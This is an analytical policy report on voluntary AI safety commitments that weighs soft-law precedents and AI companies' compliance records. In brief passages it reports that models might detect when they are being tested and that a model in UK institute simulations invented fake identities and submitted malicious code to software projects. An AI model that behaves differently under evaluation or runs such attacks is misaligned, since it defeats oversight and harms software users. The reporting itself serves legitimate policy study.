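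Soft commitments can harden over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not legally binding, but states later turned much of it into treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. However, the covenant was not adopted until 1966, and an AI model may be out of date within a year. Rules also don't always harden. Abbott and colleagues point out that the rules on whaling stayed about as legalised as before, while those on exchange rates became less so.

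A public promise can also give people grounds to demand that it be kept. After the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to record how their government was breaking it. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who thinks a launch is too early can point to the promise that the chief executive signed, and a member of Parliament can ask the minister whether the company has kept it. Both would find this easier if the promise were more specific.

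The best reply to the sceptics is probably that governments learn from voluntary testing. Blackman, Lyon and Sisto (2006) model countries with weak environmental regulators and find that, under certain conditions, voluntary agreements lead to more public investment in the capacity to regulate. Governments are in a similar position with AI because they are new to testing it. Officials who have tested several models will have a better idea of what a law should require, which also makes their threat to pass one more believable. An institute can learn a lot even when sharing a model is no burden to the company, although it will learn less if the company withholds the models that the company itself finds most worrying.

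## How often have non-binding agreements been kept in other fields?

Governments keep most of their environmental promises to each other, even though they can rarely punish a breach. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, counts more than 140 multilateral environmental agreements and finds only two major ones with a working procedure for dealing with violations. Where researchers have measured compliance, it is high and often perfect. Most of these agreements are legally binding treaties, but they give some idea of how governments behave when breaking a promise carries no penalty.

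Victor's main explanation is that the promises are easy to keep. In 1985, European countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions to 30% below the 1980 level within eight years. Several complied almost as soon as they signed, because they were already regulating sulphur to clean up city air. A country can comply with the Ramsar Convention on wetlands by listing one site and making a minimal effort to protect it. Compliance can even be accidental. *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997) points out that Russia kept many of its pollution commitments in the 1990s because its economy had shrunk.

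A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that an agreement changed anything. To find out whether it did, researchers have to estimate what the parties would have done without it.

### Promises between governments

Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998), in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, call an agreement effective if it changes behaviour in ways that help to solve the problem. Their book contains fourteen case studies in eight areas, including whaling, the ozone layer and pollution of the North Sea. Case studies like these have no comparison group, so the researchers have to judge whether the agreement changed behaviour. The 1997 essay from the same project acknowledges that nobody can be certain how a voluntary scheme on trade in hazardous chemicals would have worked if it had been binding.

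According to the essay, non-binding texts do have an advantage, because they let the keenest governments promise more. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, reach a similar conclusion from three cases, mainly, they think, because soft law is more flexible. Flexibility also makes promises easier to escape. The costly North Sea commitments on nutrient pollution applied only to sensitive coastal areas. Norway's parliament classified the country's entire coast as sensitive, while Britain declared that none of its North Sea coast was.

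In the largest test, *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding. They found such goals in 80 treaties, sorted these into eight groups by subject, and traced each group's history to see whether governments had made costly changes that they would not otherwise have made. The goals could have made a difference in only two groups, acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer, and even there they mostly encouraged governments that already wanted to act. The study was designed to find the goals' maximum possible effect, so their real effect may be smaller.

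Binding law can also make a weak agreement look effective. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares the UN's Sofia Protocol, a 1988 agreement on nitrogen oxides, with an EU directive on emissions. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in countries under a rule with the change in countries outside it. The directive caused the reduction in emissions that had seemed to come from the protocol, probably because the EU could enforce the directive.

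*Commitment and Compliance* (Shelton, 2000) makes a broader comparison, covering human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance. Shelton presented the early findings in a 1999 talk, which de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999) summarise under the same title. Countries complied well with the UN resolutions against driftnet fishing, which stated clearly what countries had to stop doing. Compliance was poor with the environmental norms of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, where no member took the lead and hardly anyone followed up. In general, specific duties worked better than vague ones, and promises not to do something worked better than promises to act.

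Two of Shelton's findings are discouraging for the AI memoranda. Very few of the non-binding agreements in her project existed without some related binding law, and states were easier to regulate than companies and other private bodies. But these are impressions from about fifteen cases that the project did not choose at random.

### The European car makers' promise

Agreements between a public authority and an industry resemble the AI memoranda more closely, and Europe has a well-documented example. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission that by 2008 its members' new cars would emit 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre on average, about 25% less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean carmakers' associations promised the same for 2009.

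ACEA's promise was much more precise than any published AI memorandum. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999) names the test for measuring emissions, gives an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, and provides for joint monitoring. In it, the Commission also explicitly threatens to propose a law if ACEA misses the target or makes too little progress, unless the cause is outside ACEA's control.

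The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives the results in grams per kilometre, adjusted for a change in the test.

| Association | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European (ACEA) | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese (JAMA) | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean (KAMA) | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

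ACEA missed its target by 12 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 grams of theirs, though they had an extra year and the financial crisis had pushed buyers towards smaller cars.

The interim range probably did some harm. ACEA beat it comfortably in 2003, but the range was lenient, since steady progress from 1995 would have lowered the average to about 158 grams by then. European makers then had to cut 4.5 grams a year to keep their promise, but over the next three years they cut less than 1 gram a year. Meeting the interim goal had also weakened the Commission's case for a law. According to EU Monitor, the range was only indicative and not an additional commitment, although the Commission attached special importance to it.

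Monitoring was also slow. The official figures for 2004 would come out only some 20 months after that year ended, according to *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a 2006 briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The promise was also collective, so no company had its own target, and a maker of heavy cars could leave the emissions cuts to makers of small ones. Only Fiat, Renault and PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, came close to 140 grams, according to Reynaert (2014), *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*. All three mostly sold small cars.

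The Commission carried out its threat, announcing in February 2007 that it would propose a law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) followed two years later. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, with a target for each manufacturer adjusted for the weight of its cars. A company over its target paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. Reynaert calculates that a maker at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed €1,280 per car, when the average car cost about €22,000. The Commission also had to publish every manufacturer's results each year.

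Emissions then fell much faster. Reynaert followed car sales in seven European countries from 1998 to 2011 and found that emissions fell 14% between 2007 and 2011, before any fines were due. ACEA's average had fallen by less than 6% in the six years to 2006. The law covered every major maker, so he could not compare them with makers outside it. Other things also changed at the same time. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) mentions record oil prices and new car taxes as well as the coming regulation.

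Some of the improvement existed only in the laboratory. Reynaert's *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (2021), the published version of his study, attributes part of the 14% to manufacturers gaming the tests. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* that laboratory emissions fell by 16% from 2009 to 2019, but emissions on the road fell by less than 7%. Manufacturers paid only about €20 million in fines for 2013 to 2019. Making the target binding gave them a stronger reason to pass the test, so flaws in the test mattered more. A law on AI testing could go wrong in the same way if models can detect when they are being tested.

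A government that relies on the threat of a law should also consider how long the law may take to apply. The regulation took full effect in 2015, 17 years after the promise. The car makers had no binding target for the first 14 of those years, until the phase-in began in 2012.

### Toxic chemicals, Dutch energy and English salt

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and the EPA announced that they had reached the 50% goal a year early. But the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began.

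Economists disagree about how much the programme contributed. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied 123 chemical firms and estimated that it reduced their releases of the listed chemicals by about 28%. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, concluded that participants were just continuing an earlier decline. The later result is more worrying for a government that wants to claim credit, because a company that is already improving has an obvious reason to join.

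The Dutch government had better results with its covenants, which are agreements negotiated with whole industries. In the 1990s it signed a series of them on energy, most of which aimed to improve efficiency by 20% between 1989 and 2000. Industry achieved about 22%. *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?* (Rietbergen, Farla and Blok, 2002) compares this with estimates of what companies would have done anyway, and attributes between a quarter and a half of the savings to the covenants and the policies around them.

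However, the covenants are only partly a success for soft law. The energy agreements were contracts under Dutch private law, and the government supported them with subsidies and advice. Each company had to write its own energy plan and report on it every year. A company that refused to take part could face stricter conditions in its environmental permit, which it needed to operate. The government could therefore put pressure on individual companies without waiting for parliament to pass a law that applied to all of them.

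England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, launched in 2011, was much looser. Food and drink companies, among others, chose pledges from a list and reported on their own progress. Knai and colleagues (2015), who evaluated the deal for the government, judged that many of the actions companies listed were already under way, or probably were, when the companies signed.

Salt provides a more exact test because England already had a voluntary scheme for it before the deal. From 2003 to 2010, the Food Standards Agency set salt targets for many kinds of food and checked on progress. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Laverty et al., 2019) found that men's daily salt intake fell by about 0.20 grams a year in that period, but by only 0.11 grams a year under the deal. The fall among women also slowed. Companies may have made the easy cuts first, and the study had no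 comparison country to rule this out. But neither scheme was legally binding, so the law can't explain the difference. The agency's targets and close monitoring are a plausible explanation.

### Responsible Care and outside inspection

In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and other risks. The American trade association made participation a condition of membership in 1988. Members assessed their own compliance. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it did not do so in the programme's early years.

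King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used data on the toxic releases that American plants must report by law, and adjusted for each plant's size, its industry and the toxicity of its chemicals. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that when nobody punished members for doing nothing, poor performers could use the programme's good reputation to protect their own.

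*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that plants owned by members of the programme released about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. Yet a companion study found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. One explanation is that an accident destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, an AI company may be more careful to avoid losing control of a model in its own data centre than to prevent harm to strangers from its customers' use of the model.

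From 2005, the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. This made it harder for a company to claim procedures it didn't have, but a certified company could still pollute because the auditors checked procedures, not results.

Studies of ISO 14001, a similar international standard for environmental management, suggest that audits like these can help. It also requires an outside audit and sets no limit on pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied about 3,000 American plants and found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

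Who pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. In one group, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, as usual. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors in the second group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. This is stronger evidence than any of the other studies provides, because the researchers assigned plants to the two groups at random.

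### Bank capital, a soft standard with hard law behind it

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, has no power to make law. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets. Capital here means money from shareholders that absorbs losses. The members mostly met the 1992 deadline, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard.

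The Basel capital standard for banks was non-binding, but each regulator wrote it into its own country's rules, and a bank that fell short could lose its licence. Countries had a reason to do this because the United States and Britain had agreed on a common standard in 1987 and seemed ready to apply it to any foreign bank that wanted to operate in New York or London. Japanese banks in particular needed access to both cities.

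The committee later added public grades. In 2014 it rated the European Union's version of its newer rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. The EU did not hurry to change its version, so embarrassment alone had limited effect. Compliance did not make the banks safe either, because many met the ratio while buying assets that the rules wrongly treated as low-risk. Some of these banks needed rescuing in 2008.

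### Volunteers are different

Comparing companies that join a programme with companies that stay out can be badly misleading. Suppose the companies that join were already cutting pollution by 5% a year, and the rest by 2%. A programme that did nothing would then appear to add three percentage points to the annual cut. But if companies with bad records join to improve their image, a useful programme may look harmful.

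| Study | Comparison | How it deals with the problem | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon on 33/50 | Firms that declined to join | First predicts which firms would join | Cuts that began before 1991 |
| King and Lenox on Responsible Care | Non-members in the same industries | Follows companies over time | Members may have changed in other ways |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger on Responsible Care | Similar plants owned by non-members | Predicts membership from factors that should not affect a plant's own pollution | Those factors may affect it after all |
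| Reynaert on cars | The same makers before 2007 | The law covered every maker | Oil prices and taxes |
| Laverty and colleagues on salt | The trend before 2011 | Looks at the whole population | The easy cuts may have come first |
| Benveniste and colleagues on treaty goals | The policies they would have expected without the goal | Traces each decision in detail | The researchers' own judgement |
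| Duflo and colleagues on auditors | Plants with ordinary auditors | Chance decides the group | Other countries may differ |

The studies that deal with this problem most carefully tend to find smaller effects, as with 33/50. AI will be harder to study than chemicals because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of chemical plants, and the developers that signed early were already working with the safety institutes.

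### What the successes had in common

*Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* describes the research comparing binding and non-binding commitments as equivocal, but says that precise obligations and an effective way of dealing with breaches are essential. The cases here mostly support that. The driftnet resolutions, the energy covenants and the Basel ratio all set fairly exact requirements. But the car makers' promise was just as exact, so precision alone does not ensure compliance.

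In the Dutch and Basel cases, the authorities could also penalise an individual company for falling short, through its permit or licence. The European Commission could only threaten the whole car industry with a law that would take years. Regular checks by someone other than the company helped too, as they did with salt and in Gujarat. The Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* credits regular review conferences for the success of the Helsinki accord, a non-binding agreement between states.

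Companies keep some promises without much of this because they benefit from doing so, as chemical makers did from preventing accidents. Other promises are broken without bad faith. The IPCC's *Working Group III*, summarising research on environmental treaties, notes that governments often break commitments through poor planning or miscalculation. In such cases, help may work better than punishment, and a safety institute is well placed to provide it.

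The British and Australian AI memoranda resemble the Responsibility Deal more than they resemble the Dutch covenants. They set no measurable safety target, and the governments have no permit to withhold. Unlike the officials who ran the Responsibility Deal, the British institute tests some of the companies' products itself. It could use those tests to check a company's promise if the company made one that was specific enough.

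## How well have AI companies kept their promises to governments?

AI companies began making formal safety promises to governments in 2023, about a year before the first American testing agreements. Nobody has audited the companies' whole record of keeping these promises. The evidence consists of one systematic study, some reviews by campaign groups, and press reports about particular models.

### The White House commitments of 2023

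In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test new models by attacking them, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly on what their models can do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run a copy of it. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

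In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count.

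Two of the researchers each scored every company on their own, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, but two people tossing coins would have agreed about half the time. The researchers gave the commitments' vague wording as a core reason for the disagreements. If two careful readers often can't agree whether a company has kept a promise, a government would also find it hard to accuse the company of breaking it.

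OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average across all 16 companies was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The scores also varied widely between promises.

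| Promise | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 100% | Companies want customers to know this anyway |
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | 92% | Falls to 84% without the companies that make no such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
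| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% | No company scored |

The figure for model weights is 17% in the study's summary but 22.9% in its results section. Only 17% fits the individual scores the study describes.

Scoring from public documents misses what companies do in private. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights very well and say little about it, because describing its defences in detail could help a thief. The 17% therefore measures how much protection the companies have shown the public, and the true figure could be much higher.

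The method can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some images of abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic got their points for sharing information with governments because they had signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. But those memoranda are also non-binding promises, and although they permit access, they don't show how much access the testers got.

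The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. There was similar doubt about whether the 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals changed what companies did.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

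At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made new promises to the British and South Korean governments. The list of signatories in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) overlaps with the White House list but adds companies such as xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would not accept. The frameworks were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, as DSIT announced.

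Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Meta published one a week before the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then, and Mistral had nothing. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, found that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). This test is strict, because a company that published a decent framework with one element missing fails it, as does a company that published nothing.

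Still, the watchdog could announce its findings nine days after the deadline because the companies had promised a specific document by a set date. Wang and colleagues needed 30 indicators and hundreds of documents to reach similar findings about the White House commitments.

Reviewers have been fairly critical of what the frameworks contain. The most recent large review, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI and Mistral, which had both signed in Seoul, failed. These grades cover much more than the frameworks, and a panel chosen by a different group might have graded more leniently.

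The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

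A promise to stop that lapses when a competitor keeps going is much weaker than the one the companies made in Seoul in May 2024. A company can defend the change by arguing that if it stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous model will exist anyway, and a less careful company may own it. But every signatory knew it had rivals when it made the original promise.

The four companies seem to have faced few consequences for the change. Anthropic kept first place in the index that criticised it, because the index compares companies with each other. If all the leading developers weaken the same promise, none of them looks worse than the rest. California's SB 53 wouldn't have stopped them, since it lets developers loosen their frameworks.

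### Did the companies promise to let Britain test their models?

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). At the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park that November, he announced that governments and companies would test new models together before release.

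The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official record of the Bletchley meeting, contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. It says that the participants, including the companies, "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that new models should be assessed both before and after release.

The two sides soon disagreed about what the commitments required. In February 2024, people close to the companies told the Financial Times that the institute's tests did not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a release, and urged the institute to work faster. China Daily's account of the story also quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A few months later, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with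 the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the commitments seemed to have fallen through.

It is unclear whether anyone broke a promise here. Anthropic and OpenAI did if Sunak described the private conversations correctly, but not if the Bletchley document is the whole agreement. The companies have never published what they told him. This is a good argument for written memoranda, even weak ones, because a signed text at least shows what the parties agreed to.

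Access improved after that. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that by November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models in a year, including one from OpenAI. Officials told Hersey that further testing would be easier with the law ministers had promised. More than two years later, Britain still has no such law.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes its safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the model was almost certainly covered by Google's promise to the White House to publish a report on every major new model. Google had scored 77% in the study by Wang and colleagues, which stopped collecting evidence three months before the release.

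Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, and on 28 April it published a longer one with details of specific tests. The longer card mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain whether and how outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, took part in testing.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, thought that the late report broke only the spirit of one Seoul commitment, but that Google had explicitly broken another by refusing to tell reporters whether any government had tested the model.

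Google replied that it was keeping all its public commitments and that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the release. Google had earlier explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", although it had already offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users. The parliamentarians asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it.

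Google's defence on timing is a reasonable reading of the Seoul commitments, which set no date for the report. Its silence about the testers is harder to excuse. Google had promised only to explain what outsiders had done, so it could have kept its promise with one sentence saying that the British institute had not yet seen the model, though admitting this would have been embarrassing.

Other companies have similar gaps in their records. TIME notes that OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and that xAI had published none for Grok 4 more than a month after its launch. OpenAI also announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Companies can avoid a promise without openly breaking it if they decide which models it covers.

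The parliamentarians' letter did not lead to a law or a fine. Just over three months later, the British government signed its memorandum with Google DeepMind. The memorandum still doesn't require the company to give the institute access to models before release, even though the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the company had given comparable American organisations access before the release, but not the British institute. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was an earlier case, by Google's own account.

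Anthropic did not explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1, one of its most powerful models, from the UK's safety testing institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a government spokesperson who avoided criticising the company and said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Anthropic had promised Britain only continued collaboration, so by the government's description it kept its promise despite withholding the model.

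Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI released more models, and the White House asked both companies not to share them with the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a US official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If that is true, the policy might also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. In October Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access. When asked how long this would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

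American tests don't fully replace British ones. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

### What does a count of tests show?

NIST had counted more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026. This is decent evidence that companies cooperate, particularly since some of the models were still unreleased when CAISI tested them. But the total also includes tests done after release, and it counts evaluations rather than models, so CAISI might have tested 40 models once or ten models four times.

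A count of tests also leaves out the models that testers never saw. If a company released ten models in a year and shared only the eight it considered least risky, the institute could truthfully report eight tests without having examined the two the company considered riskiest.

The published test results show better than the totals do that government access to the models is more than a formality. In April 2026, the British institute found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects in 29.2% of the institute's runs, inventing fake identities and submitting malicious code (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*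 (2026) describes a harder test, which both models solved, on a realistic company network where the testers had planted no weaknesses. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off for that test, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

It is much harder to find out what companies do with the results. NIST writes only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". There is some evidence of fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session, so OpenAI had a strong reason to fix them quickly even without an agreement.

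Neither institute has announced a fix that would delay a profitable launch, which would be a better test of the agreements. A peer has claimed that Anthropic released two models despite the British institute's findings, which would suggest that such findings don't always delay a launch, but the claim is unconfirmed. NIST has mentioned unreleased models, but a company may hold back a model for reasons unrelated to the tests. The clearest evidence of a formal request for a delay still comes from OpenAI's own safety committee.

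An institute could fill much of this gap without revealing secrets by publishing each year how many major models each company released, how many of those the institute tested beforehand, and how many serious faults the companies fixed before launch.

### Which promises do companies keep?

The table sorts the main promises by how precise they are, how burdensome they are for a company to keep, and how easily outsiders can see a breach. The ratings are rough judgements.

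| Promise | Precision | Cost | Visibility | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | Medium | Very low | High | All 16 companies kept it |
| Mark AI-made sound and images | Medium | Low | High | Mostly kept |
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | High | Low | High | Mixed; several late or incomplete |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | High | Low | High | Half the companies showed nothing |
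| Publish a safety report for each major model | Medium | Medium | High | Often late, sometimes missing |
| Explain whether governments tested a model | High | Low, unless the answer is awkward | High | Google gave no answer for months |
| Give the British institute early access | Low | Medium | Low | Better since 2024, with gaps |
| Protect model weights | Low | High | Low | Unknown; little public evidence |
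| Stop if risks pass a threshold | Low | Very high | Medium | Four companies weakened it |

How much a company would lose by keeping a promise seems to be the best guide to whether it does. Every company kept the promise that also served as advertising, and four leading developers weakened the one that could make them give up a whole model. The rewards for reporting flaws are an exception. They are cheap, and Wang and colleagues expected companies to publicise them to attract more reports, yet half the companies showed no evidence of offering them. Perhaps some didn't want outsiders looking for flaws.

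How precise a promise is doesn't by itself predict much about whether companies will keep it. Companies broke vaguer promises, and they also missed the exact deadline for safety frameworks. But the exact deadline let outsiders identify which companies had missed it, whereas people still disagree about whether anyone broke the promises made at Bletchley.

The effect of visibility is the hardest to judge, because the study by Wang and colleagues gives a company zero both when it fails to keep a commitment and when it keeps one without disclosing it. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report even though the press could see it was missing, and OpenAI and xAI also left gaps that anyone could see. Visibility doesn't help much if a company loses little when people notice a breach.

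These patterns are based on only nine promises and could easily be due to chance. Compliance was also 34 percentage points higher among members of the Frontier Model Forum than among other signatories, and a government that signs with OpenAI or Anthropic can probably expect better compliance than one that signs with a less safety-minded developer.

Companies may also be changing the kind of promise they make. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic building closer relationships with government testers as the industry retreats from public pledges. Expert testing may well reduce risk more than a published pledge does, but only the company and a few officials know whether it handed over its best model, whereas anyone can check whether it published a report.

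## Can state pressure make a voluntary agreement compulsory in practice?

A government may be able to hurt a company that breaks a promise, even if it can't sue. In 2026 the US government put heavy pressure on AI companies while maintaining that its arrangements with them were voluntary. Other governments can learn from these events how much such pressure achieves and what its drawbacks are.

### The June order and GPT-5.6

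On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models that are good at hacking. Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which officials help choose.

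The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. A developer therefore can't tell from public documents whether its model is covered. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The administration had considered a 90-day review period before reducing it to 30 days. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) report in *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block, that the White House withdrew an earlier version of the order after technology executives had gathered for the signing ceremony. The final order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

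That clause only stops officials from citing the order as authority for a licence. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Adam Conner's Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls this a stark contradiction of the order, though it contradicts the order's spirit more than its wording.

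The government then turned to OpenAI. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Stan describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened. The request came out of talks with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology.

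OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June. It said it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about 12 days. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI, but nothing NIST has announced about that agreement lets officials choose the company's customers, so the government seems to have obtained more through its request than through the agreement.

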